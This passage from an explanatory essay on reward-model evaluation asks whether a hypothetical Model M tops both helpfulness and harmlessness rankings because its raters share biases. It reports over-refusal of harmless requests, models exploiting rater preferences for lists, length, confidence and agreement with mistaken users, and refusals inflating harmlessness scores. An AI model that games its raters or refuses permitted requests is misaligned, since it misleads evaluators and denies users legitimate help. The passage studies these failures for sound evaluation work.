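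For the greatest thing, the Llama raters ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma raters did. The Gemma raters ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, medium-sized by the usual convention. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

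Published reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two raters was widest at the start of training, narrowed, and then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Larger data sets narrowed it further, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to overcome most of the difference. Raters built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons.

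A helpfulness rater and a harmlessness rater built on the same base model therefore probably share some leanings. If M also comes from that base model, it may favour the same words as its raters and gain on both scores. This is an inference, because Christian and colleagues scored single words instead of full responses, and their raters learned general preferences instead of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A leaning towards "freedom", for example, might raise a helpfulness score but lower a harmlessness score.

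Raters can share less error if their base models come from separate training runs, even when the runs follow the same procedure. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then turned each copy into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 raters per size.

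The 25 raters were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed when one rater chose the best of 32 responses to a request for help. With the largest raters, the chosen response scored 1.71 points above an average response on the rater that chose it, 1.51 on other raters from the same pretraining run, and 1.38 on raters from different runs. About 0.20 points of the apparent gain were therefore specific to the rater that made the choice, and another 0.13 were shared only by raters from the same run.

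Eisenstein and colleagues also averaged five raters' scores to choose summaries, which they compared with those of the original language model. The summaries chosen by five raters from different pretraining runs won 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five raters from the same run and 85.3% for a single rater. Another reward model trained on the same preference data judged the summaries, so these percentages may include errors common to all the raters.

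### The same preference data and annotators

Separate pretraining runs didn't remove every shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues used their helpfulness raters to train an assistant, and the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50% with three of the five individual raters and with all five combined. In the preference data, only about 8% of responses contained lists, and lists were about as common in rejected responses as in preferred ones. Training on the summarisation raters doubled the length of summaries and the amount of text copied from the original post. When the raters rewarded factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers.

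The preference data slightly favoured longer summaries and copying, but not lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation produces responses far from those in the preference data, and that the raters all extrapolate to these responses in the same mistaken direction. A data set can therefore lead to a shared error without containing an obvious bias, so checking whether the annotators preferred lists would not have revealed this error.

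Coste, Anwar and colleagues got more encouraging results the same year in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained five raters from a single pretrained model and combined their scores by either taking the lowest or penalising disagreement. They saw no over-optimisation with either rule in best-of-K selection. However, a larger reward model both supplied the preference labels and scored the final outputs, so the experiment couldn't reveal a bias that all five raters had learned from the labels.

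An evaluation can also overrate a model when the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward model used to optimise it. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their optimised models with a larger reward model trained on the same data, and again with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on it. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more cases where further optimisation made responses worse.

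Many public reward models share preference data. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) count more than 500 trained on HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons published by Bai and colleagues. Splitting one data set between two raters isn't enough to make them independent. Bai and colleagues used one such rater to train an assistant and the other to measure the result, but Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both raters' base models were trained on the same text. Any habits common to the annotators would also appear in both halves of the data.

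### The halo effect

One such habit is the *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one quality raises a person's ratings of other qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that people's ratings of someone's separate qualities seemed to reflect a general view of that person as good or inferior. The reverse, in which a bad impression of one quality lowers the other ratings, is called the horn effect. An annotator who likes a response's clear writing may rate it as both more helpful and safer, and may rate a clumsily worded response lower on both.

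High correlations between ratings don't prove a halo effect, because the qualities themselves may be correlated. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and overall helpfulness in HelpSteer2, a collection of human ratings of assistants' replies. A halo effect could produce this correlation, but so could the fact that wrong answers are seldom helpful.

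*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) separates the two possibilities more carefully for student essays, which people and language models had scored on several traits. The raw correlations between traits were high for both, at 0.48 to 0.79 for twelve language-model judges and 0.54 to 0.74 for trained human raters. Most of this correlation reflects real differences between writers, because a good writer tends to do well on several traits. The paper therefore fits a statistical model to the scores, subtracts the model's predicted score for each trait, and correlates the remainders. This remaining correlation is called residual halo.

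The judges' residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For the human raters, it was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of essays and as high as 0.26 elsewhere, with a pooled value of 0.148. The judges showed much more halo than the most discriminating human raters and about as much as the least discriminating. Human scores from a different essay exam had a residual halo of 0.48, so whether the judges show more or less halo than people depends heavily on the people and the test.

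These figures describe raters who each scored several traits of the same essay. M's two reward models each score one attribute, so halo can affect them only through their training data. That could happen with data from Dai and colleagues or Ji and colleagues, where crowdworkers ranked the same answers on both attributes. It is less likely with data from Bai and colleagues, where crowdworkers judged each response on only one attribute, though good writing could still impress both groups of annotators. The risk is more direct when an evaluator asks one language model for both scores.

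### Surface features that both raters reward

A surface feature can explain a double top rank only if it raises both scores by more than it should and M has more of it than the other models. Suppose the feature varies between models with a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to genuine quality. One extra unit of it raises the helpfulness score by b₁ and the harmlessness score by b₂, although the responses are no better. Then

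contribution to the correlation of the scores = b₁ × b₂

contribution to M's scores = b₁ × x for helpfulness and b₂ × x for harmlessness

where x is M's level of the feature, measured from the average model. If polish has b₁ = 0.4 and b₂ = 0.3, it accounts for 0.12 of the observed correlation of 0.3. A model two standard deviations above average in polish gains 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness.

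Blanket refusal usually fails this test because b₁ and b₂ have opposite signs. A model that declines every doubtful request gives fewer harmful answers, but it also turns away people with good reasons to ask. With b₁ = −0.4 and b₂ = 0.5, refusal would contribute −0.20 to the correlation and make it rarer for one model to rank at the top on both measures.

Tanwar and Atanasova found that two raters can disagree strongly about refusal. They trained separate reward models on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, using small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models as bases. One test, XSTest, includes both requests that sound dangerous but deserve an answer and requests that deserve a refusal.

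| Correct choice | Helpfulness raters | Harmlessness raters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the request | 91% right | 6% right |
| Refuse the request | 12% right | 99% right |

The helpfulness raters nearly always preferred the answer, whether or not the request deserved one, and the harmlessness raters nearly always preferred the refusal. With raters like these, refusing more often can't raise both scores if they come from the same prompts. But if the helpfulness test contains only plainly innocent requests, such as recipes, a model can refuse every borderline request in the harmlessness test without lowering its helpfulness score. Evaluators should therefore include borderline requests in both tests.

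Length, polish, a confident tone and favoured vocabulary are better candidates, but there is little evidence that they raise harmlessness scores. A longer response to a risky question might score higher because it adds warnings, or lower because it adds dangerous detail. The favoured words in Christian and colleagues' study come from raters of general preference, and Eisenstein and colleagues' lists come from helpfulness raters. b₂ could therefore be near zero for either length or vocabulary.

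In Tanwar and Atanasova's data, superficial appeal misled the helpfulness raters more often than the harmlessness raters. LLMBar tests whether a rater picks a response that follows the instruction over one that doesn't but may look better. On its four adversarial sets, the helpfulness raters chose the correct response only 21% to 41% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The harmlessness raters were right 64% to 74% of the time.

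This may not count against polish as a shared bias, because the harmlessness raters may have chosen correctly on LLMBar by preferring whichever response tried less hard to help. On an easy set of ordinary comparisons from AlpacaEval, they were right only 18% of the time, compared with 87% for the helpfulness raters. To find b₁ and b₂ for a particular pair of raters, an evaluator has to vary the feature while keeping the content fixed.

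### Neurons that serve both objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova also identified the 10% of neurons (the individual units of a neural network) in their reward models that were most active on helpfulness data, and the 10% most active on harmlessness data. About half of the neurons in either set were in both, compared with about 30% when they drew the same number from each layer at random.

To find out what these neurons did, they ablated selected neurons, which means setting their activity to zero. In the harmlessness raters, ablating the harmlessness neurons reduced accuracy on harmlessness tests by an average of 12 percentage points and slightly improved accuracy on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness raters, ablating the helpfulness neurons reduced accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. Neurons that improved accuracy on one objective therefore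 tended to reduce it on the other.

The next test used raters trained on both kinds of data at once:

| Neurons ablated | Change on harmlessness tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Active for both objectives | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Active for harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Active for helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared neurons clearly mattered most, but there were also more of them, which could account for some of the difference. If two sets of equal size share half of their combined members, the shared group is twice as large as the group found only in either set.

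Two raters that depend on the same neurons may not share a bias, because those neurons can play a different role for each objective. Tanwar and Atanasova tested this by copying the shared neurons' activity into the mixed rater, first from a helpfulness rater and then from a harmlessness rater. They scored each test +1 if both copies changed the mixed rater's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tests, the difference was much smaller, at −0.04 compared with +0.09.

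At least on harmlessness tests, then, the same neurons often have opposite effects on the two objectives. Shared neurons would cause shared bias only if they raised both scores for a feature that merited neither increase, but this experiment measured accuracy instead. The reward models were small, and larger ones might separate the objectives more cleanly.

### The effective number of raters

The *effective number of raters* expresses shared error among raters who judge the same quality. If k raters have errors of equal variance v and every pair of errors has correlation r, the error in their average has variance

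v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With n independent raters it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

n equals k if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For any positive r, n cannot exceed 1/r, however many raters are added. In the earlier example of ten raters who all overrated polish, the errors correlated at 0.83, so the ten were equivalent to only 1.2 independent raters.

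Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated r for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with their most common answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so

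n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. The first five judges already provided 1.96 of this.

Unanimous agreement was much weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on about 99.98%. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in Kohli's simulation of independent judges.

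The difficulty of some pairs explains little of the correlation between judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs on which people disagreed to a similar extent, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. A stronger objection to blaming shared bias is that some pairs have no clearly correct answer, so departing from the most popular label isn't always a mistake. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

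Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Judges from different families had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.44 for judges from the same family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456.

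Human annotators did better. Kohli estimates that ten of them were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent annotators, depending on the data set. This comparison somewhat favours the human annotators, because the simulated annotators' labels came from the same pool that determined the correct answers.

In a second task, closer to what M's raters do, the nine judges chose the better of two responses in 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, a test for reward models. The majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, but the judges' errors correlated at 0.44, which made the nine judges equivalent to 1.99 independent ones. A panel can therefore be accurate and still gain little from its size, because its judges tend to make the same mistakes.

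### Different designs, the same errors

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether a different kind of judge would make different mistakes. They compared two decision models (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider) with three language models that reason before they answer (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Decision models return probabilities for a fixed list of answers without writing any text. All five models judged essays, conversations and other texts against rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria.

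On all seven sets of texts with graded criteria, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. For HelpSteer2, with Jev as the decision model, agreement averaged 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. These figures are weighted kappas, which correct for chance agreement and penalise large disagreements more than small ones. The pattern was the same with the Decider.

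A shared standard stricter than people's could explain some of this, and Jev and the language-model judges did give lower grades than people on six of the seven sets. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore also examined repeated errors. They started with the 12 graded verdicts in each set on which a decision model was most confident and wrong, and checked how often the language-model judges gave the same wrong answer. They then compared that rate with how often those judges gave that answer elsewhere for the same criterion and human label.

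| Decision model | Errors repeated by the language-model judges | Expected without shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected figures already allow for general strictness, so the excess must come from something about the particular texts, though not necessarily from a flaw in the judges. On texts that several people had graded, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on criteria those people had disagreed about. Rao and Callison-Burch also consider shared training, overly literal reading and grading conventions missing from the rubrics, but say their data can't distinguish these causes.

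The Decider shares lineage with one of the three language-model judges, although their designs differ. Its developers used GPT-5.6 Sol, a sibling of that judge, to label some of its training data. Someone comparing only the companies and model types would have missed this connection.

### What such correlations could mean for Model M

The formula for the effective number of raters doesn't apply directly to M, because averaging a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score doesn't give a better estimate of either quality. But the correlation between the raters' errors still affects how much of M's two scores could be shared bias.

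Suppose rater error makes up 0.3 of the variance in each score, as in the earlier example, and correlates at 0.44 between the two raters. The shared bias B then has a variance of 0.3 × 0.44, or 0.13, and accounts for a little under half of the observed correlation of 0.3. Its expected value for M is

(2 × 0.13 / 2.6) × (2.5 + 2.5) = 0.5

The table repeats the calculation for other correlations and also removes each rater's private error. It keeps the earlier reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and assumes independent noise.

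| Correlation of the raters' errors | Expected shared bias in each score | Estimated genuine helpfulness | Estimated genuine harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| 0.44 | 0.5 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | +1.1 | +0.7 |

Even when the raters' errors are uncorrelated, the estimates fall well below M's repeatable scores of +2.1 and +1.7, because each rater's own error still helped M reach the top. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 lowers each estimate by about another half point. The evaluator therefore needs to know both how large the raters' errors are and how strongly they are correlated.

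The 0.44 is only a placeholder. Kohli measured it across individual comparisons, using prompted language models that all judged the same quality. M's case depends on how a helpfulness rater's average errors correlate with a harmlessness rater's across models. That correlation could be higher than 0.44 if both raters reward the same style, or negative if they respond to caution in opposite ways, as Tanwar and Atanasova's raters did with refusals.

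## Tests that vary the response, the prompt or the rater

An evaluator who suspects that polish raised both of Model M's scores can rewrite M's answers more plainly and see whether the scores fall. The evaluator can also give M requests where always obliging the user, or always being cautious, leads to the wrong answer. A third test is to use a second pair of raters from a different lineage and check whether M still ranks highly.

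### Rewriting the response

*Controlled rewriting* changes one feature of an answer and keeps the content. A language model rewrites each answer under an instruction such as "make this plainer and change nothing else", and both raters score the result. Comparing the average scores of polished and plain answers doesn't isolate the effect of polish, because the polished answers may also be more accurate.

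The rewriting model usually changes other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to begin with a consonant. One of these reviews scored −7.6 on a reward model. GPT-4o changed the opening but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by two points.

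Their solution is to rewrite each review twice and compare the two rewrites. When GPT-4o changed the review back to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so comparing them gives an effect of zero, which is correct. Across the experiment, the two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the experimenters added, while the single-rewrite estimate got steadily worse. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

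An evaluator could apply the method to M as follows:

1. Label the answers of all the models as polished or plain.
2. Have a language model rewrite a sample of answers into the opposite style, then rewrite the results back into the original style.
3. Check that the facts, warnings and refusals have survived.
4. Score both rewritten versions with both raters, and subtract the plain version's score from the polished version's.
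5. Multiply the average difference by how much more often M's answers are polished than other models' answers are.

Suppose polish adds 0.8 reward points to an answer's helpfulness and 0.6 to its harmlessness. If 90% of M's answers are polished, compared with 40% for the average model, polish raises M's average rewards by 0.4 and 0.3 points relative to the other models. If average rewards vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.5 points on each rater, these gains equal 0.8 standard deviations on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness. Without this advantage, M's repeatable scores would drop from about +2.1 and +1.7 to about +1.3 and +1.1.

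Rewriting twice correctly estimates a feature's effect on the reward if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect adds to the feature's. Changing the length could easily violate the first condition, because a model may add new information when it lengthens an answer and drop some when it shortens one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats model-written rewrites as approximations, since nobody can generate a version of a text that differs in exactly one respect. Reber and colleagues found that adding a feature to answers without it can have a different effect from removing it from answers that have it. For M, whose answers are already polished, the effect of removing the polish is more relevant.

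Even a clean result shows only that the raters reward polish. If clear headings help readers find what they need, part of the 0.8 points is deserved. People would have to judge whether the polished versions are better, and by how much.

### Biases in strong reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models with controlled changes of this kind. Four were at or near the top of a public benchmark, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

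Fein and colleagues tested for length bias with school maths problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. Padding doesn't make a correct answer wrong, so a rater should choose the padded answer over the incorrect one as often as it chooses the original. The older rater chose correct answers more often when they were padded. Several newer raters chose them less often, and the researchers suggest that efforts to remove a preference for long answers had gone too far. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a long-winded model has an advantage.

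Fein and colleagues also tried to correct some of the biases. For length, they averaged the rater's internal activity on padded answers and on concise ones, and took the difference as a direction p of length 1. They then removed that direction from the activity h on every new answer before the rater computed its score:

corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

| Bias | What they found | What the correction achieved |
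|---|---|---|
| Length | All five raters were affected, but not in the same direction | Reduced the bias |
| Dislike of hedging | Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt | Reduced the bias |
| Answer position | All five favoured some positions in a list of options | Reduced the bias in three raters |
| Agreement with the user | Raters preferred a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, on questions they otherwise got right | Couldn't reduce this without other losses, such as less agreement with users who were right |
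| Style of particular models | Rewards correlated weakly with how typical a text was of a given model, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 in the strongest cases | Fein and colleagues argue that a simple correction can't work |

The length correction slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test for reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each rater chose the best of 64 answers, the average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

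With access to the raters' internal activity, M's evaluator could correct the raters and rescore all the models. If M dropped on both lists, the corrected bias had probably helped it. But the correction doesn't cover bias toward the style of particular models, which could matter a great deal if M writes like the models whose answers the raters were trained on. The five raters also measure general preference, so these results don't show whether a separate harmlessness rater would have the same biases.

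### Adjusting for style statistically

It is cheaper to leave the answers alone and estimate the effect of style from existing scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for a single reward model trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons of Bai and colleagues, among other data. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses in 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the two features that the training was meant to reward, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. Revel and colleagues then fitted the equation

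reward = constant for the prompt + sum of (β × feature) + error

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. β is the number of points by which the reward rises when the feature is present and the other labelled features stay the same.

Harmlessness was worth 2.09 points and eloquence 0.81. In an earlier version of the rater, which hadn't been trained on these comparisons, the figures were −0.85 and 1.40. Training therefore moved the rater towards rewarding harmlessness, as intended, but the rater still gave a sizeable reward for eloquence.

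Revel and colleagues also had a small language model rewrite the style of 1% of the pairs. The rater's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71% on the rewritten pairs. Among the features they examined, only a change in tone had a statistically significant effect. When the answer that people had preferred became less positive, the odds of a new error were 13% higher. They rewrote each answer only once, so other changes the rewriting model made may have contributed to the drop.

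Statistical adjustment can remove real quality from a model's score. Suppose a rater ignores polish, but quality and polish correlate at 0.5 across models because careful developers work on both. Regressing the models' scores on their polish would still give a slope of 0.5, so a model two standard deviations above average in polish would lose one standard deviation of deserved score. Controlled rewriting would correctly show that polish had no effect on this rater.

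Recent results from a ranking based on human votes show how much is at stake. Compar:IA is a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, added style to the Bradley–Terry formula for these votes:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), with d = β_A − β_B + sum of (γ × difference in style feature)

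Each γ measures how strongly a style feature predicts winning, and the β values give the adjusted ranking. With formatting, length and language features included, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

There is no clear sign that the adjusted ranking was more accurate. Among 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the raw ranking had a rank correlation of 0.717 with the index, and the fully adjusted ranking had one of 0.635. The 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. Models that people preferred also tended to use more formatting (a correlation of 0.60), but this correlation could arise either because formatting sways voters or because good models format more. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

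Their formula includes a term for each model, which partly protects against the problem in the example because the γ values no longer reflect stable differences between models. It can't remove the problem entirely, since a single model's better-structured answers may also be its better answers.

The choice of style features also affects the results. A one-standard-deviation difference in bold text went with 27% higher odds of winning when bold text was the only style feature in the formula, 19% when other formatting was included, and 11% once length and language were added. *WorldPM* (2025) found length more important than formatting in its tests of preference models. In *Decentralized Arena* (2025), where language models do the judging, controlling for length, headers, lists and bold text together worked better than controlling for only one of them.

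Correcting one feature can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), penalizing length during training shortened a model's average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. If M's developers trained it with a length penalty, its answers could be short and still benefit from a preference for confidence.

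The same work tested a published correction that reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five raters. After the correction, however, the four strongest raters preferred shorter answers within prompts, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. An evaluator who corrects for length should check the correlation within prompts and, when comparing models, between them.

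### Prompts on which a fixed manner fails

A model can score highly because raters like its manner, such as being always obliging or always careful. *Conflict prompts* are requests where such a manner leads to the wrong answer. Some are harmless but sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill garden weeds. In others, the pleasing answer would be harmful. For example, a user might argue that a double dose of a painkiller must be safe because shops sell it without a prescription, and ask the model to confirm this.

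*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a systematic way to write the harmless requests. It lists 18 types, including words with two meanings, fiction with harmful themes, and technical terms that sound alarming out of context. A language model writes several prompts of each type, and a safety classifier removes any that are truly harmful. A second filter removes prompts that the model being trained failed to answer. That filter makes sense for training data, but an evaluator testing M would need to leave it out because it would remove the prompts M fails on.

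The test itself has three steps:

1. Give the same harmless and harmful requests to M and to the other models, with identical settings.
2. Have people, or a classifier checked against people, decide whether each response gave the help requested.
3. Report the share of harmless requests answered and the share of harmful requests declined, without averaging them.

M's two reward models shouldn't grade this test, because they could reward the failures it is meant to find. Tanwar and Atanasova's helpfulness raters favoured almost any answer over a refusal, and the strong raters that Fein and colleagues tested often preferred agreement with a mistaken user.

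Suppose there are 200 requests of each kind:

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests declined |
|---|---|---|
| M | 190 (95%) | 188 (94%) |
| An obliging model | 198 (99%) | 130 (65%) |
| A cautious model | 120 (60%) | 198 (99%) |

Each of M's percentages has a margin of error of about 3 points. M clearly distinguishes the two kinds of request, while the obliging model answers too many and the cautious model too few. If most of the other 99 models also got about 95% and 94%, M's result would still be good, but it wouldn't explain why M ranks first.

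M could also pass this test and still rank highly because of its polish, since a model with shallow but well-presented answers may recognise dangerous requests as well as any other. Passing is therefore evidence that M is not indiscriminately helpful or cautious, but it does little to show whether raters overrate its style.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both kinds of failure in 21 models with publicly available weights. The table shows results for five of them on OR-Bench, a large set of requests designed to test for unnecessary refusals.

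| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, so a model can avoid unsafe answers without refusing many harmless requests. Airavata-7B did badly on both, refusing two fifths of the harmless requests and giving unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones.

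Across all 21 models, the two failure rates had a correlation of −0.032. This result comes closer to measuring the between-model correlation needed for M than studies of individual responses do, although it uses failure rates instead of reward scores. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, which includes the 0.3 used in the running example. The models are also small or old by current standards, and the two language models that judged the responses agreed much less about unsafe answers than about refusals.

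The settings need to be identical because refusal can depend on details unrelated to the request. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of harmless but toxic-sounding prompts when they were sent as plain text and 63% when a blank image was attached. Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate hardly changed, from 16% to 13%. Claude refused 2% of neutral instructions with or without the image, so a test without borderline prompts would have missed the effect.

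Grading can also introduce errors. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used a classifier to label responses as refusals, hedges or engagement. When Anthropic models responded to a harmful request by pointing the user to support services, the classifier labeled the response as engagement, although it gave no harmful help. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), refusals received the lowest possible harm rating, so Claude models looked especially harmless partly because they refused most often. Frequent refusals could raise M's harmlessness score in the same way, and its refusal rate on harmless requests would indicate how much helpfulness it loses as a result.

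### Changing the raters

The last test comes from psychology. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out that tests of two different traits can give similar results just because they use the same method, such as a questionnaire. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait–multimethod table*. For M, the traits are helpfulness and harmlessness, and the methods are lineages of raters.

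The evaluator needs a helpfulness rater and a harmlessness rater from each of two lineages, A and B. All four raters score the same responses from the 100 models. Suppose lineage A consists of M's original raters and the correlations across models are as follows:

| | Helpfulness, A | Harmlessness, A | Helpfulness, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, A | 0.30 | | |
| Helpfulness, B | 0.60 | 0.05 | |
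| Harmlessness, B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The two helpfulness raters correlate at 0.60 and the two harmlessness raters at 0.50, so raters from different lineages largely agree when they score the same attribute. Some of this agreement comes from chance variation in the responses, because both raters score the same ones. Helpfulness and harmlessness correlate at 0.30 when both raters come from the same lineage, but at only 0.05 when they come from different lineages.

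To see what this implies, split the shared bias B in the score equation into a part V, common to raters of every lineage, and a part L, which only raters of the same lineage share. If these parts are independent of each other and of quality, then

correlation within a lineage = covariance of Q₁ and Q₂ + variance of V + variance of L = 0.30

correlation across lineages = covariance of Q₁ and Q₂ + variance of V = 0.05

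Subtracting gives L a variance of 0.25, so lineage accounts for five sixths of the original correlation of 0.30. If general competence had produced the 0.30, it should have raised both M's helpfulness score from A and its harmlessness score from B, so the correlation across lineages should also have been about 0.30. Luck shared between the two attributes can't explain the difference, because it affects both correlations about equally.

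This argument depends on the correlations of 0.60 and 0.50. If the scores from lineage B's raters were mostly noise, helpfulness and harmlessness would also correlate weakly across lineages, but the two helpfulness raters would disagree too.

The expected value of L for M follows from the same formula as before:

(2 × 0.25 / 2.6) × (2.5 + 2.5) = 0.96

Subtracting this from M's repeatable scores leaves about +1.15 for helpfulness and +0.75 for harmlessness.

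Based on this table, if we knew only M's +2.5 on lineage A's helpfulness rater, we would expect M to score +1.5 on lineage B's helpfulness rater. Once we know that M also scored +2.5 on lineage A's harmlessness rater, the expected score falls to +1.25. Two high scores from the same lineage suggest that the lineage favours M, so the second high score is slight evidence against M's helpfulness here.

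These are averages for models with M's scores, so M may differ. The evaluator already has M's scores from lineage B and should look at them directly. The 95% range for the helpfulness score is wide, from about −0.3 to 2.8. A score of +2.4 from B would be good evidence that M's first score didn't depend on lineage A, while a score of +0.3 would suggest that it did.

The difference between 0.30 and 0.05 is uncertain too. With 100 models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.44. With 30 models, it would run from about −0.09 to 0.59, so the evaluator couldn't conclude that lineage mattered.

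### When different companies are not different lineages

Buying a second pair of raters from another company doesn't guarantee a second lineage. Three of the reward models tested by Fein and colleagues illustrate the problem:

| Rater | Company or institute | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork | Qwen3 8B |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Allen Institute for AI | Llama 3.1 8B |

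The first and third come from different organisations but share a base model. The first and second share Skywork's training procedure but have different base models. Only the second and third differ in both base model and training procedure.

Even those two may share public preference data. Fein and colleagues note that answers from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models are common in widely used public data sets, so separately trained raters could learn to favour the same models' styles. Developers may also use the same commercial language model to label their data, as with the Decider. Raters with no known connection can still make the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel did.

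Revel and colleagues tested a reward model before and after training it on the comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo, which was trained separately, agreed with people on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times, but on only 34% of those it got wrong both times. The two models could share an idea of helpfulness and harmlessness that differs from people's. But Revel and colleagues also found that the two responses in many of the pairs were hard to tell apart, so some of the human choices may have been close to arbitrary.

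Hidden overlap between lineages makes the test underestimate bias. Suppose L has a variance of 0.25, but half of it comes from preference data that lineage B also used. The correlation across lineages then rises from 0.05 to 0.175, and the difference falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The evaluator would attribute about two fifths of the 0.30 to lineage instead of five sixths. The remaining 0.05 in the original table could also be a bias common to all raters, because changing lineages doesn't affect V.

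The test can also overestimate bias. If lineage A has a more capable base model, both its raters might recognise strengths that lineage B's raters miss. L would then include real quality, and subtracting L would penalise M for something it does well. Before choosing a second lineage, the evaluator should list each rater's base model, preference data and source of labels, and check that raters from both lineages are about equally accurate on comparisons with known answers.

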